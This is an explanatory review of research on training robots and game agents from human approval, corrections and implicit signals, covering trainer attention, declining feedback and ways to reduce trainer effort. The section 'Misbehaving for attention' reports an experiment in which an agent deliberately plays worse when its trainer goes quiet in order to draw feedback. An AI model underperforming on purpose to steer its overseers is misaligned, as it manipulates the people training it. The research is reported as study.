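These results are good evidence that COACH can learn quickly on a physical robot, but the comparison with TAMER favoured COACH because the trainer gave less praise as behaviour improved. That strategy suits COACH but works badly with TAMER. The difference in training times between the TurtleBot and Nexi also does not show which algorithm learns faster, since the TurtleBot made at least 45 times as many decisions per minute.

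### A prosthetic arm

Some people control a powered artificial arm through electrodes on the skin that pick up electrical signals from their muscles. These signals vary from person to person and change over time, so a specialist often needs to recalibrate the arm. *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) tested whether approval and disapproval could train the controller instead.

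The arm was a simulation of a small commercial robot arm, and the muscle signals were recordings from one able-bodied person who reached out, relaxed and pulled back their arm at ten-second intervals. The controller had to turn the recordings into wrist and elbow movements that matched these positions. A trainer watched the simulated arm with the target position drawn over it and pressed keys to give feedback of +0.5 or -0.5. To make the task easier, the controller first learned to move each joint separately and then both together.

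After less than ten minutes of interaction with the trainer, the arm stayed close to its targets for most of a test that used recordings from another day. A controller trained with a programmed reward did the same after two and a half times as many steps. However, the researchers had fixed both training lengths and did not measure which controller learned faster.

Unlike TAMER, this controller maximised the trainer's signals over time, with a discount factor of 0.99. That was high enough to cause problems in Knox and Stone's maze, but discounting applies at each step, and the arm took a step every 5 milliseconds. A future reward therefore lost half its weight in about a third of a second.

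The arm sometimes settled consistently above or below a target, largely because of how the trainer chose to reward it. Pilarski and colleagues saw this as a sign that users could adjust an arm to their own preferences. Inconsistent feedback was more dangerous, because the controller made more varied movements when the signals differed from its predictions. This would help it adapt if the user's wishes changed, but it also meant that a careless trainer could ruin a good controller.

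Someone wearing such an arm would have to control it and judge it at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) extended the method to this situation in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*.

### What hardware adds

The simulated arm took 300,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, which would last 25 minutes on a physical arm. Larger tasks take far longer. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, a survey by Welte and Rayyes (2025), describes a four-fingered robot hand that needed 4 to 7 hours to learn from its own attempts, or 2 to 3 hours if it started with 20 demonstrations. By contrast, a hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019 gathered the equivalent of 13,000 years of experience in simulation, using more than 900 computer processes in parallel. A single physical robot can't make several attempts at once, and a person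 can't watch hundreds of simulated copies.

A physical robot can also break things, including itself, and someone has to put everything back after a failed attempt. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm teaches a humanoid to walk on a treadmill. The arm holds the humanoid upright, gradually reduces its support, uses a force sensor to detect falls and lifts the humanoid back into position. The system also calculates the reward. Without such equipment, a human trainer would have to do much of this while judging the robot's actions.

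Watching for danger also requires different timing, because approval and disapproval refer to something the robot has just done, while a collision warning has to come before the collision. Nexi's stop button could prevent an accident, but pressing it switched learning off, so the robot learned nothing about the action it had been about to take.

### Objecting before the robot moves

In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) proposed letting people judge an action before it happens. They compared this with shouting at a dog as it inches towards a steak, when it has done nothing wrong yet but its intention is obvious.

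In one prototype, the robot Nexi says the name of its next planned action, such as "left", while it is still carrying out the current one. The trainer has two extra buttons to approve or disapprove of the plan. The agent matches these signals to its announcements with the same delay formula it uses for completed actions. It then stores the planned action, the state in which it expects to take it and the trainer's signal as another example for its human reward model. The robot can therefore learn to avoid walls without ever hitting one.

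This could save time as well as prevent damage. With the step lengths from 2013, a wrong turn and the turn back take at least five seconds. It also gives a separate button to trainers who would otherwise press the approval button to encourage a move the robot hasn't made yet.

Disapproving of a plan lowers the predicted signal for that action, but the robot will still take the action if it predicts an even lower signal for every other action. The trainer therefore still needs a stop button. With four feedback buttons, the trainer must also decide whether each response concerns the past or the future. Knox and colleagues hoped to tell the two apart by the trainer's tone of voice, and to have Nexi show its intentions by moving its eyes, head and torso. They had not yet compared training with and without the new buttons. The method also needs slow actions, since a robot that decides 30 times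 a second has no time to announce each decision.

### Corrections and takeovers

Robot researchers now more often ask people to show a robot what it should have done. In a takeover, a person takes control during the task, steers the robot out of trouble and hands control back. In a directional correction, the person indicates only how to change an action, such as "more to the left".

Welte and Rayyes list 17 works that use corrections of some kind and seven that use evaluations, with two in both groups. Of the seven, only TAMER and COACH rely on approval and disapproval alone. The survey is about imitation learning, which favours corrections, but its explanation for the difference applies more widely. Evaluations demand less skill from the trainer but give the robot less information, so it has to try more actions, some of them dangerous. Corrections can also improve a robot that has already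 learned from demonstrations. In one project they describe, corrections raised performance by 33 percent on six household tasks with a pair of robot hands.

*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference most directly. It compares directional corrections, right-or-wrong labels and demonstrations as ways to guide a reinforcement learning agent's exploration. To learn equally fast, the agent needed five times as many right-or-wrong labels as directional ones in a simulated billiards game, and almost ten times as many in a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way past obstacles. In the robot task, 350 to 500 directional labels were enough, but so were 50 to 100 demonstrations.

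The number of directions each label rules out helps explain the gap. In the navigation task, the researchers counted a direction as right if it was within 20 degrees of the correct one. A label of "wrong" therefore rules out only 40 of the 360 degrees, while "further clockwise" rules out about half. A robot that picks directions at random will be wrong eight times out of nine. Right-or-wrong labels would be more informative once the robot had improved and was choosing between a few plausible directions, as a TAMER agent does later in training.

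A program supplied the labels for these comparisons, so they measure how much information each kind of label contains, not how well people provide it. The researchers then gave 500 directional labels themselves in less than 40 minutes. A policy trained on these labels in simulation worked on a physical ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with only minor scrapes. At the same pace, ten times as many right-or-wrong labels would take more than six hours.

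Takeovers are common in current work on robot arms. Researchers often compare new systems with HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning system that also learns from an operator's interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) adds software that can intervene in the operator's place. Compared with HIL-SERL, it improved average success by 8.6 percent and cut human interventions by 57 percent on five physical tasks, such as folding a towel and inserting a computer memory module.

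The saving in attention may be much smaller. The intervention rate for its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), counts only the steps that a person controls. A person can still override the robot for safety, so they also have to watch it between interventions. The rate leaves out that watching, as a count of key presses does.

People are also worse at takeovers than one might expect. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They sensibly tended to step in when it had stopped making progress, but the action they chose was better than the robot's own in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. Measured against the shortest solution, every participant's takeovers were also less efficient than their demonstrations. Takeovers are harder with more complicated robot bodies. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoids, treats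 takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples and cites evidence that a poor handover can make the robot jerk into a new pose.

Credit assignment is also a problem here. If a human takes over during a run that ends in success, the run contains both the mistakes that made the takeover necessary and the recovery from them. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for learning from all these steps in the same way.

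A takeover also shows that the person judged the robot to be doing badly enough to need help. The results from *Q-OIL* suggest that this judgement can be more reliable than the steering that follows. Welte and Rayyes describe two methods that ignore how the person steered and treat each takeover only as a signal of disapproval, training the robot to avoid being interrupted. *OHP-RL* (2026) similarly uses takeovers to guide changes to the policy instead of treating them as demonstrations to copy. Another method in the survey lets people mark an action as bad when they can't correct it.

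### Where approval is still useful

Approval is most useful when only the person knows the right answer, such as whether a robot has come uncomfortably close. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 studies of robots that work with people and learn from their feedback. Seven studies used ratings, including simple yes-or-no ones, and seven used comparisons. Ten of the 20 were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. The reviewers concluded that human feedback alone was not enough to train these robots, which generally needed to practise in simulation first.

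They also ran an experiment with 44 people, who sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a robot carried crates around them. One group could give a thumbs up or down on the robot's distance whenever they liked. The other group was prompted for a rating after every third delivery and had to answer. The prompted group gave more ratings, about nine per person compared with five, with no clear difference in mental effort. But 93 percent of their ratings were positive, compared with 78 percent in the other group, and their ratings were a much poorer guide to how safe people said they had felt.

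This supports letting trainers choose when to respond, but the prompts arrived just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged praise. The robot also did not learn from the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show which group would have trained it better.

A robot's appearance may also affect the signals people give. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had 14 people press keys to judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. They gave 2.65 positive signals for each negative one when the robot's screen showed a cute face, and 1.71 when it showed a plainer face. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Both groups of recordings contained as many failures as successes, so people were generous to the robot with either face.

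Guided practice can improve people's scoring. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) asked 20 novices to score eight movements of a small robot arm with a slider, without the time pressure of live feedback. The correct scores were not obvious. The researchers wanted smooth motion that would not damage the arm, so a large movement straight to the target deserved the lowest score. Half the novices practised with the correct scores visible. This guidance improved the robot's learning by 89 percent on the skill they had practised and by 70 percent on a new one.

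## How trainers' attention holds up

Practice can teach people which movements to approve of, but they still have to keep their minds on the agent for the whole session. For the person in the corridor with two buttons, this takes four kinds of effort:

- Watching means following the robot through every step, including the many that call for no response.
- Judging means deciding whether a move was good. With a myopic agent, this includes working out where the move will lead.
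- Responding in time means pressing before the learning program stops connecting signals with that move. The limit was 0.6 seconds in Mountain Car and 4 seconds in Deep TAMER.
- Staying consistent means giving the same verdict on the same move in the fifteenth minute as in the first, unless the trainer has deliberately raised the standard.

A Tetris trainer has until the next piece lands to respond, so the hard part is judging the move. In Mountain Car, judging is easier but the trainer has little time to respond. A trainer's speed and judgement can also decline separately. A bored trainer may still press promptly without thinking much about which button to press.

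Researchers measure how much feedback people give more often than whether it is correct. Of the 20 robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, eight counted the amount of feedback and five measured mental load. Only two checked whether the feedback was correct, and one looked at its timing.

### Whether judging is easier than demonstrating

Knox and Stone never measured whether giving approval takes less mental effort than demonstrating or advising. In a later paper, which Li and colleagues quote, they speculated that giving approval "places less cognitive load on the trainer".

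Researchers usually test such a claim with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task they have just finished on scales such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 percent of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used NASA-TLX.

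*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) comes closest to testing Knox and Stone's claim. People either watched agents perform tasks or demonstrated the tasks themselves, while a device tracked blood oxygen in their brains by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. On average, they rated demonstrating as more demanding than watching. They rated watching agents play two games, Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird, as the least demanding.

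This agrees with Knox and Stone, but the study compared demonstrating with watching alone. Viewers had no buttons to press and no deadline to meet. The researchers wanted to infer the agent's performance from viewers' brain activity so that they would not have to report it. A TAMER trainer must also judge the agent's behavior and respond within a second or so, which probably narrows the gap between demonstrating and giving feedback.

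Coroiu and colleagues also used the questionnaire in their virtual workshop, where prompting people for ratings nearly doubled the number they gave. They found no credible difference in mental load between the prompted group and the group that chose when to respond, but the estimate was imprecise. The difference was -0.15 on the study's normalised scale, with a plausible range from -0.78 to 0.48, so prompting could still have raised or lowered mental load.

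Rating also demanded little of people, who gave fewer than ten ratings on average in a session of up to 15 minutes. Deep TAMER's Bowling trainers gave about 1,000 signals in the same time. Both groups in the workshop rated the robot, so the experiment can't show how much effort rating added.

Another limitation of NASA-TLX is that people fill it in after the task, so one score for a whole session can't show whether the twelfth minute was harder than the second. A better test of vigilance, the ability to keep noticing things during a long watch, would be to have the agent make obvious mistakes at known moments and count how many the trainer misses early and late in the session. Training experiments have mostly relied on how often trainers give feedback, which is a cruder sign of attention.

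### Five months in a chat room

An unusually long record of approval signals comes from LambdaMOO, an online community where people met and talked entirely through text. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues described a software agent that operated there and learned from users' rewards and punishments. They published their first results in 2001, seven years before TAMER.

Cobot operated in the Living Room, a popular public space. Every few minutes, it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up sports or politics, remark on how quiet the room was, or introduce two people who had not yet talked. It could also start a "roll call", a local word game in which one user might say they were tired of a news story and everyone who agreed joined in.

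Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Cobot also counted a virtual hug as a weaker reward and a virtual spanking as a weaker punishment. It applied all feedback to the last action it had chosen, so users had minutes to respond instead of fractions of a second.

In five months, 254 users gave Cobot 3,171 rewards and punishments. Cobot took 63,123 actions in that time, so about 95 percent of its actions drew no response. The users had come to talk to each other, and nobody had asked them to watch Cobot. Most soon lost interest in training it, or never had much. 218 of the users responded 20 times or fewer, and only 15 responded 50 times or more. One user, whom the researchers called User M, gave 594 responses, nearly a fifth of the total.

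Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. For most users, it had so little to learn from that the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random. For User M, it learned to choose roll calls 99 percent of the time, which matched the rewards M had given. When M was in the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls.

The average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. Even User M and another devoted trainer, User S, responded less and less often as Cobot learned to do what they liked. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success with human trainers, although in reinforcement learning a falling reward is normally a sign that the agent is getting worse.

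Cobot's developers had two explanations for the decline in feedback. One was that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot for getting things right or to punish an occasional mistake. The other was that tastes changed, because LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and a habit that had amused them could become irritating. Cobot should continue what satisfies users and change what bores them, but its records can show no feedback in either case.

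MacGlashan and colleagues suggested trying COACH on tasks like Cobot's. They noted that diminishing feedback had caused problems in the Cobot work and that COACH can tolerate it.

### Satisfied, resigned or tired

Feedback also declines in sessions that last only minutes. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reports that trainers in several TAMER studies gave a lot of feedback early in training and very little later. *Learning Something from Nothing* cites similar evidence that trainers respond neutrally more often as time goes on.

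This decline is harmless if the trainer stops because the agent no longer needs help. It also saves the trainer's time, since a TAMER agent can carry on alone. The decline is a problem if the trainer gets bored or tired while the agent still has a lot to learn. A count of presses can't distinguish these cases, but knowing how well the agent was doing when the presses stopped helps.

The nine Tetris trainers of 2009 seem to have had sensible reasons for stopping. Most stopped by the fifth game because they expected no further improvement. Knox and Stone also wrote that trainers usually stopped once the agent played satisfactorily.

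Calling agents that cleared about 66 lines per game "satisfactory" may be too generous. Some trainers may instead have run out of ideas for improving the agent and resigned themselves to its performance. They had no way to find out whether different signals would have worked better. The agents could not improve once the trainers stopped giving signals, so the flat scores in the later games are not independent evidence that the trainers were right to stop.

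People kept going for longer in a Tetris experiment by Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, where they could train an agent at home as often as they liked for a week. Most of the improvement came in roughly the first 400 to 600 piece placements, and the last of the 16 people who used the ordinary TAMER interface had stopped by about 2,800. On the whole, these trainers did not quit while their agent was still improving quickly.

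Knox and colleagues tested more directly whether people give less feedback once an agent seems good enough. They told 27 people they were teaching a Tetris agent and another 30 they were critiquing a recording of one, though every agent was in fact learning from the feedback. Several of the researchers expected the teachers to give much less feedback once their agent played reasonably well. The critics would have no such reason to stop, so their agents might even learn more.

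Over 720 placements, the two groups responded about equally often and their agents played about equally well. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by more than four to one on both measures. This counts against the idea that trainers ration their feedback according to what the agent needs. However, the trainers were instructed to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, which left them little freedom to do so. None of these results rules out trainer fatigue.

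### Misbehaving for attention

If people respond less when an agent does well, the agent might win back their attention by doing badly. Knox and colleagues built such an agent for their experiment comparing greedy and misbehaving agents. They had in mind the popular belief that a child's misbehaviour can be a cry for attention.

The agent kept a running measure of how often its trainer was responding. After each placement, it updated two numbers:

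- a = 0.2 × old a, plus 1 if the trainer responded
- b = 0.2 × old b, plus 1 in every case

The response rate was a / b. If a trainer responds to every placement, a and b both settle at 1.25 and the rate is 1. After one silence, a drops to 0.25 and the rate to 0.2. A second silence lowers the rate to 0.04, and one press then raises it to about 0.8.

The agent ranked all possible placements by predicted signal and picked five: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. It then chose one of these at random, and the worse ones generally became more likely as the response rate fell.

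Thirty people trained agents of this kind. Another thirty trained agents whose misbehaviour followed the response rate of a matched trainer from the first group, so they saw the same sort of misbehaviour, but it did not depend on their own attention. The other nineteen trained greedy agents.

Making agents react to silence did not clearly get trainers to respond more often. Across all 79 people, the groups' response rates did not differ significantly. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than 10 lines, since a bad move stands out only if the agent usually makes good ones. Among them, from the third block of 80 placements onwards, trainers whose agents reacted to silence responded somewhat more often than trainers of greedy agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

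Even that result needs caution, because the researchers chose these trainers after seeing how well their agents played. If they dropped a trainer from either of the misbehaving groups, they dropped the matched trainer too. This left 16 of the 19 people with greedy agents but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups. Later papers sometimes cite the experiment as showing that misbehaviour draws more feedback, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

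Knox and colleagues also proposed a test of why the misbehaving agents had learned less well. It would keep the placements each agent had made but replace the trainers' signals with those of a fixed scoring rule. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the cause would be their placements rather than the trainers' frustration.

The measure of attention also fluctuated sharply. After a single silence, a trainer who had paused to think about a difficult placement had the same low response rate as one who had looked away. An agent that penalizes pauses to think may encourage trainers to press quickly instead of carefully.

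### Showing trainers how the agent is doing

In their week-long Tetris experiment, Li and colleagues added a bar graph above the board for some trainers, without changing how the agent played. They recruited 70 people online and analysed the 51 who trained an agent properly. Of these, 16 saw no graph, 16 saw how many lines their agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw how uncertain the agent was about each placement.

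The agent counted as uncertain if the current board was unlike any board on which it had received feedback. It found the three most similar boards with feedback and combined their distances from the current one:

uncertainty = 0.55 × nearest + 0.3 × second nearest + 0.15 × third nearest

If the distances are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. When the trainer presses either key, the current board becomes a board with feedback, at a distance of 0. The three distances are then 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty falls to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. The researchers hoped that the graph would direct people's attention to unfamiliar boards, where the agent most needed help.

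Both graphs kept people training for longer. The table gives the increases over the group without a graph, whose agents cleared 926.5 lines per game in the end:

| | Graph of past scores | Graph of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | +220% | +128% |
| Placements during training | +565% | +274% |
| Key presses | +165% | +390% |
| Final lines per game | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

People who saw the uncertainty graph pressed the most and trained the worst agents. People who saw past scores pressed about 60 percent less often per Tetris piece than those without a graph. Their total presses rose, but the number of pieces placed rose much more, so they seem to have watched a lot of play and given feedback selectively.

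Both groups trained for longer and pressed more often by statistically significant margins, but the differences in final play were not significant (p = 0.27 for past scores and p = 0.24 for uncertainty). With 16 to 19 people per group and such variable Tetris scores, the experiment was too small to determine which graph produces better agents, but nearly five times as many presses brought no visible benefit.

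Li and colleagues suspected that people had started pressing keys just to lower the uncertainty bar. Either key lowered it, whether or not the trainer had an opinion about the placement. To test this, they took the recorded sessions of the group without a graph and added random approvals and disapprovals to some of the placements that had received no feedback. When they did this for 25 percent of those placements, the resulting agents were about as uncertain and played about as badly as those in the uncertainty group.

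The match was good early in training, while the agents were still improving. After that, a rate of 50 percent fitted the uncertainty figures better, so people may have become more careless once the agents stopped improving. The simulation shows that random pressing could explain the poor results, but not that people actually pressed at random.

Random button presses are worse for a TAMER agent than no presses. Random approvals and disapprovals average out to 0, so over time they erase the approval that trainers gave earlier to a familiar placement. Counting silence as a score of 0 would have the same effect.

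Trainers in the uncertainty group also responded to a wider range of boards, including many stacks that were high in the middle and low at the sides. Trainers who gave feedback on a narrower range of boards, as those with the graph of past scores did, had better agents. In both this experiment and the one with misbehaving agents, extra feedback helped little when it concerned placements that didn't matter or that the trainer had no real opinion about.

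The prompted ratings in Coroiu and colleagues' workshop fit this pattern, since they were more numerous but less informative. Li and colleagues summed up the effect of the graphs with the management saying "you get what you measure". They concluded that encouraging people to give feedback helps only if they don't feel forced to judge moves they have no strong view about.

### Families at a science museum

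The next experiment was about ten times larger. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. Of these trainers, 352 were children and 209 were adults. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) reported the first results in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*.

Up to four relatives or friends trained their own agents in the same room for 15 minutes, facing away from each other. They pressed keys to approve or disapprove, and all of them saw a graph of their agent's past scores. The researchers varied two things. Some people also saw a leaderboard with the names, scores and ranks of everyone in their group. Some heard that they should train the agent with their facial expressions as well as the keys, although the agent learned only from the keys. (The recordings were for research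 on reading approval from faces.)

| | Keys only | Keys and facial expressions |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 109 people | 100 people |
| Leaderboard | 135 people | 154 people |

These are the 498 people whose data the researchers kept, as listed in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the full account of the study.

Mario suited short sessions because an agent trained by a person could improve quickly. Before the museum study, one of the researchers trained agents that reached 120 points on the first level within 12 attempts. Sarsa, learning from the game's score, had needed about 500 attempts to do as well. A more elaborate version of Sarsa needed about 50, and reached almost 150 points after 300.

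The leaderboard had at most a small effect. In the first report, people who used only the keys responded on more steps if they could see the leaderboard (p = 0.05), but the effect size was only 0.10 out of a maximum of 1. Their agents' final scores were not clearly better (p = 0.30). Li and colleagues later considered several factors at once and found that competition improved learning (p = 0.035), mostly among the best trainers. The full 2020 account describes the extra feedback from people who saw the leaderboard as an early trend that was not significant.

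All three reports describe the same visitors, so they don't count as three confirmations. An effect that can appear or disappear with the choice of statistical test in a sample of about 500 is unlikely to make much difference to any one trainer. The museum study also can't show whether the graph of past scores helped, because everyone had it.

In all four groups, the number of steps with feedback rose at first and then fell sharply. Trainers' satisfaction with their agents explains this drop less well than it explains the early stopping in Tetris, because most of the agents still had plenty to learn when feedback became rare. Finishing a level of Mario earns 100 points, and the average agent in each group ended with fewer than 60, about half of what the researcher's own agents had reached on the first level.

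The trainers may have been tired or bored, or they may have decided that Mario wasn't going to learn. The researchers had given them no practice session, partly because they worried that making faces might tire people before the real training began. The average could also have fallen because some people left early, as everyone was free to do.

Telling trainers to use facial expressions tested the effect of giving them an extra task. It did not reduce the number of key presses. Agents trained this way did slightly worse overall, but the difference was not significant. The 2016 analysis found a significant negative effect among female trainers, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008). The researchers looked at several combinations of age and sex, so this result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the extra task made the signals less useful but not less frequent, and counting key presses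 would not have revealed the problem.

### The trainers who disappear from the averages

Published results usually leave out the least attentive people. The museum researchers excluded data from 63 visitors. A few had practical problems, such as a missing consent form or a lost internet connection. The other 53 or so, more than 9 percent of everyone who took part, had misunderstood the instructions, disturbed their relatives, or got stuck and alternated rapidly between approval and disapproval.

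In the experiment with misbehaving agents, Knox and colleagues removed nine people for barely responding and six more for stopping too soon. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of their 48 participants for giving no ratings. All four were presumably in the group that could choose when to respond, since the others had to answer each prompt.

Removing such people makes sense in an experiment on how agents learn, because an agent can't learn from someone who doesn't teach it. But a company selling a trainable household robot couldn't exclude inattentive customers. In ordinary use, a larger share of trainers would probably give too few signals, or careless ones, than the published averages suggest.

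## Ways to reduce the trainer's effort

A household robot will have to learn from owners who don't watch it closely. Researchers have tried to make this possible by letting the agent ask for feedback when needed, changing how fast it moves, reading people's spontaneous reactions, and having another model judge the agent's behavior.

### Asking when progress stalls

A TAMER trainer decides when to give feedback, and so has to watch every step. If the agent decides when to ask for feedback, the trainer can do something else between requests. Choosing when to ask is difficult, because asking too rarely slows learning and asking constantly saves the trainer no effort.

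In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) tied the requests to the agent's progress. Their method, SPARQ, tracks a measure such as the distance to the goal. The agent asks for help if this measure worsens by more than a set amount or does not improve for a set number of steps. They suggest a step limit of one to two times the length of a typical attempt.

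The agent can make only a fixed number of requests, and it must wait through a cooldown after each one. With a cooldown of nine steps, an agent that makes no progress asks on every tenth step until it has no requests left.

Muraleedharan and J H tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube from a table. The arm trained for 50,000 steps and also learned from a task reward, which included points for getting closer to the cube. They call the source of help a "human oracle" but describe no human participants. The oracle replaced the arm's action with its own rather than only approving or disapproving, so a person in this role would have to know the right action.

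| When the arm asked | Successful grasps | Share of budget used | Requests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalled or worsened (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ made half as many requests as the agent that asked at every step. But an agent that asked at random did equally well with slightly fewer requests, so the experiment gives no evidence that SPARQ picks better moments. Muraleedharan and J H think this is because the task was simple, and expect the trigger to matter more in harder tasks.

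The task was simple, since the arm receives the cube's two coordinates and has to move its gripper there. The agent that asked at every step made only 1.33 requests per success, so an attempt must have lasted one or two steps. Judging by the figures, the budget was about five requests per attempt, and the agents on average used far fewer.

The value of selective asking depends on how much each interruption burdens the trainer. In one comparison, the researchers deducted 0.05 points per request. With this penalty, the agent that asked at every step scored highest, and SPARQ scored lowest of the three that asked. A larger penalty would favour the agents that asked less.

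Someone who answers such requests doesn't have to watch every step, but they must be available and work out what the robot is doing each time before helping. Prompting can also lower the quality of the answers, as it seems to have done in the virtual workshop where people rated a robot's distance. The trigger also needs a measure of progress, which isn't always available, since a robot can calculate its distance to a cube but not how close its owner would like it to stand.

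### Slowing down when uncertain

Another option is to keep the trainer watching but give them more time for difficult decisions. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, built a virtual dog that slows down when it is uncertain what to do. The dog lives in a simple house and learns from reward and punishment to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room".

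It learns with SABL, the algorithm by Loftin and colleagues that treats signals as evidence about what the trainer wants. From the signals so far, the dog calculates the probability p that each available action is the right one. It then sums up its uncertainty as a single number, the entropy:

H = -Σ p ln p

H is 0 when one action is certainly right and highest when all are equally likely. The time the dog takes per step, in seconds, is

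T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(-10(H - 0.5)))

| How likely each action is to be right | H | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| One action is certain | 0 | 0.51 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| Four actions at 25% each | 1.39 | 2.00 |

The dog can move fast even when it is uncertain about its task. In a long corridor, for instance, every task it is considering may require walking to the end first.

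Sixty people recruited on Mechanical Turk each trained two virtual dogs in three houses. Adaptive dogs changed speed, while fast dogs always took half a second per step and slow dogs always took two. The adaptive dog learned in significantly less time than the slow dog, with a similar number of actions. It needed significantly fewer actions than the fast dog and about as much time. People taught all three kinds of dog with about equal accuracy.

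People responded to a larger share of the adaptive dog's slow steps than of its fast ones, as the researchers had intended. One trainer reported feeling less stressed when the dog slowed down, because they had time to decide whether to reward or punish.

These gains are useful, but they save little attention because the trainer still has to watch throughout. The adaptive dog gave trainers fewer actions to judge than the fast dog did, but it took about as long to train and received about as many signals.

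The fast steps, at half a second each, may have been slightly too short. Peng and colleagues chose that length partly from Hockley's study of response times, in which people took between 0.54 and 1.09 seconds on average, so a trainer's response to one fast step could easily arrive during the next. This matters less if the dog moves fast only when it already knows what to do.

Trainers who were told in advance that the dog's speed reflected its confidence gave significantly more feedback than those who were not, but their dogs learned about equally well. Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph in Tetris had also pressed keys more often, with no visible benefit.

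Of the 87 percent of trainers who had a preference, almost three quarters preferred a constant speed, mainly because they found the dog easier to predict or control. Those who preferred the dog that changed speed often said that it behaved like a real one and showed them how well it understood the task.

### Reading the trainer's face

People smile and frown at what they watch without being asked to. A camera might capture these reactions as training signals, so the trainer would not have to press keys.

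*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* tested this with the recordings from the science museum in Amsterdam, where visitors had trained Mario agents by pressing keys. The researchers extracted two seconds of video around each of about 207,000 key presses and trained a neural network to predict from the face alone whether the key press meant approval or disapproval. They tested the network only on people whose recordings it had not been trained on.

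| What the trainers were told and shown | Presses classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Use the keys | 66% |
| Use the keys and facial expressions | 70% |
| Use the keys, with a leaderboard | 73% |
| Use the keys and facial expressions, with a leaderboard | 78% |

Random guessing was right about half the time. The network did best with people who had been told to use facial expressions and were competing with their families. Their faces moved more, and the researchers believe that those told to use expressions exaggerated them. The best result therefore came from the group whose reactions were least spontaneous, and posing an expression for every judgement is extra work.

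To test whether this accuracy was enough for training, the researchers replayed the recorded sessions and gave new agents the predicted signals instead of the real ones. In the first three groups, these agents did only slightly better than agents that received random signals. In the fourth group, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign of every press. Both scores are far below the 100 points for finishing a level.

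Even perfect recognition of approval and disapproval would therefore not have been enough here. The replay kept only the sign of each signal, whereas the original agents also learned from its strength. The strength helped them recover when trainers moved on from teaching them to run right, which earns most of the points, to teaching tricks such as picking up mushrooms. The replayed agents also learned from a game they weren't playing themselves, so trainers couldn't see their mistakes and react to them.

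The accuracy figures don't measure whether the network can distinguish feedback from unrelated expressions, which is a harder problem. The network only saw faces at moments when the trainer had pressed a key, so it never had to make this distinction. Without keys, it would have to do so all the time, and many expressions have nothing to do with the agent. One of the museum's trainers might smile at a relative's joke just as Mario walks into a pit, and the agent would treat the smile as approval.

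Even a reaction to the agent can mean the opposite of what it seems to. If people laugh whenever Mario dies in a funny way, the agent gets the same false approval each time, so the mistakes won't cancel out over a session. The researchers also had to discard the videos of 31 people because of problems such as covered faces, talking and chewing gum.

### Reading the brain's response to errors

An electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the brain's reaction to a mistake, even when the person's face doesn't show it. After a person makes or sees a mistake, the signal typically dips and then rises. Poole and Lee put the dip at 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and the peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds.

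Using brain responses as feedback could make credit assignment easier, because they arrive within half a second and don't depend on how long the person takes to choose a button. Deep TAMER has to allow up to four seconds for a key press.

However, a single response is difficult to detect. The clear curve that Poole and Lee show as an example is the average of 185 trials with one person. An agent that learns while someone watches has to interpret each response individually, mixed with other brain activity and electrical noise. A program has to filter the recording and then classify it, as with faces.

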